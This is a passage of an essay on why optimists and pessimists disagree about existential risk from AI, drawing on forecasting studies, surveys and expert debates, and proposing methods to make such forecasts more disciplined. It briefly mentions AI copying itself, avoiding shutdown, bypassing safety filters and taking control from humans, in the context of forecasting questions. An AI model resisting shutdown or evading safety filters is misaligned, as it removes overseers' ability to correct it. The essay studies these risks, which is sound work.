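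Among worried participants, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions explain little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

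The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. These abilities are close to replicability and agency, so the participants had arrived at two of the five features by themselves. Yet on average they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To show how informative their better questions were, the researchers give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1%. A bad result would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, still far from 20%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.4%.

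Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining gap to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group assumed that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Eight weeks of discussion did not resolve this clash of precedents. Much of the disagreement was also about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

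The study was small, and it defined catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing would not have counted. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers broader evidence about what divides people. It used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest. The models then looked for the disagreements from which the others followed. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present or past facts, though such facts made up 39% of the guests' premises.

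One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. They agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. They could agree on the history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it applies to AI.

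This supports the regress objection, because it suggests that forecasters differ mainly over the theory they would need to choose features. It also shows that more measurements of present systems alone would help them little. But Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said, which may differ from why they believe it. Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton, who worries about AI, as saying that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament and that he himself is "mildly depressed." If he is right, people may come up with some causal arguments afterwards to explain a mood. Fisher and Severini themselves think that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mostly disagreement about the history of technological change. The podcast evidence fits that view better than Hinton's, since people can give reasons for causal claims about how technologies develop.

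More recent surveys suggest that the disagreement is only partial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one that large occurred. People with very different forecasts can thus agree that a feature matters and whether it raises or lowers the risk, which the strongest form of the regress objection would not lead us to expect. But in the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at physical as well as mental work, so the fivefold difference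 reflects speed, a larger capability gap and less dependence on people, and the survey does not show how much each contributes.

Past accuracy doesn't identify the better side either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had been answered. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve on three benchmarks. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by spring 2026 both had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact. Both groups evidently respond to new evidence, but they can revise their forecasts in the same direction and still disagree as much as before.

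### Making it harder to choose a convenient answer

Forecasters cannot remove the need for a theory, but they can make it harder to pick features that suit a conclusion they already hold. For example, they can fix the features and the rule for selecting cases before looking at outcomes. Since they already know how the famous precedents ended, they would do better to test the features on obscure cases, such as every recorded first contact between two societies in some region and century. They could also publish predictions about future AI incidents, such as which kinds of system will try to bypass a safety filter.

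Another safeguard is to have other people score the cases. Historians could read accounts that omit the names and stop before the outcome, much as Green and Armstrong disguised most of their conflicts, and then rate each party on the five features. If they often disagree about whether a trading company counts as an agent, the definition is too vague to use, and it is better to learn this before anyone calculates a forecast. Finding enough raters is feasible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with people who worry about existential risk. Historians with no opinion about AI would therefore be better judges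 of the past cases, though somebody who understands AI still has to score AI.

Rivals could also do this work together, through adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their theories, but some learned under which conditions each side's theory held. Similar findings would be valuable for AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy might never agree on a probability, but they could perhaps agree on what a recoverable failure would look like.

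A reader of Barnett's essay suggested a simpler habit: present every analogy alongside a plausible rival and explain why the first is better. Cotra would then have to explain why the chimpanzee is a better guide than the dog, and Barnett would have to defend the opposite choice. People can do this in conversation, without a database.

Finally, forecasters should report how the answer changes with the weights. Suppose, as before, that past conquests alone would suggest a 60% chance of losing control to AI and past technologies alone would suggest 5%. If conquests get a share w of the weight, the forecast is 5% + w × 55%. A forecaster who publishes only "27%" hides the choice of w = 0.4. Readers learn more from being told that the forecast passes 10% once conquests have about 9% of the weight, and passes 50% only when they have about 82%.

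These thresholds show when the dispute over features matters for a decision. If a government would pay for better testing of AI models at a risk of 10%, nearly everyone who takes the conquest comparison at all seriously should support it, even if they disagree about the rest. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration similarly said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance. A measure as drastic as halting AI development for a decade might be justified only at a much higher risk. Then it would matter a great deal whether conquests deserve 40% of the weight or 90%, and the government would have to decide which theory of AI it believes.
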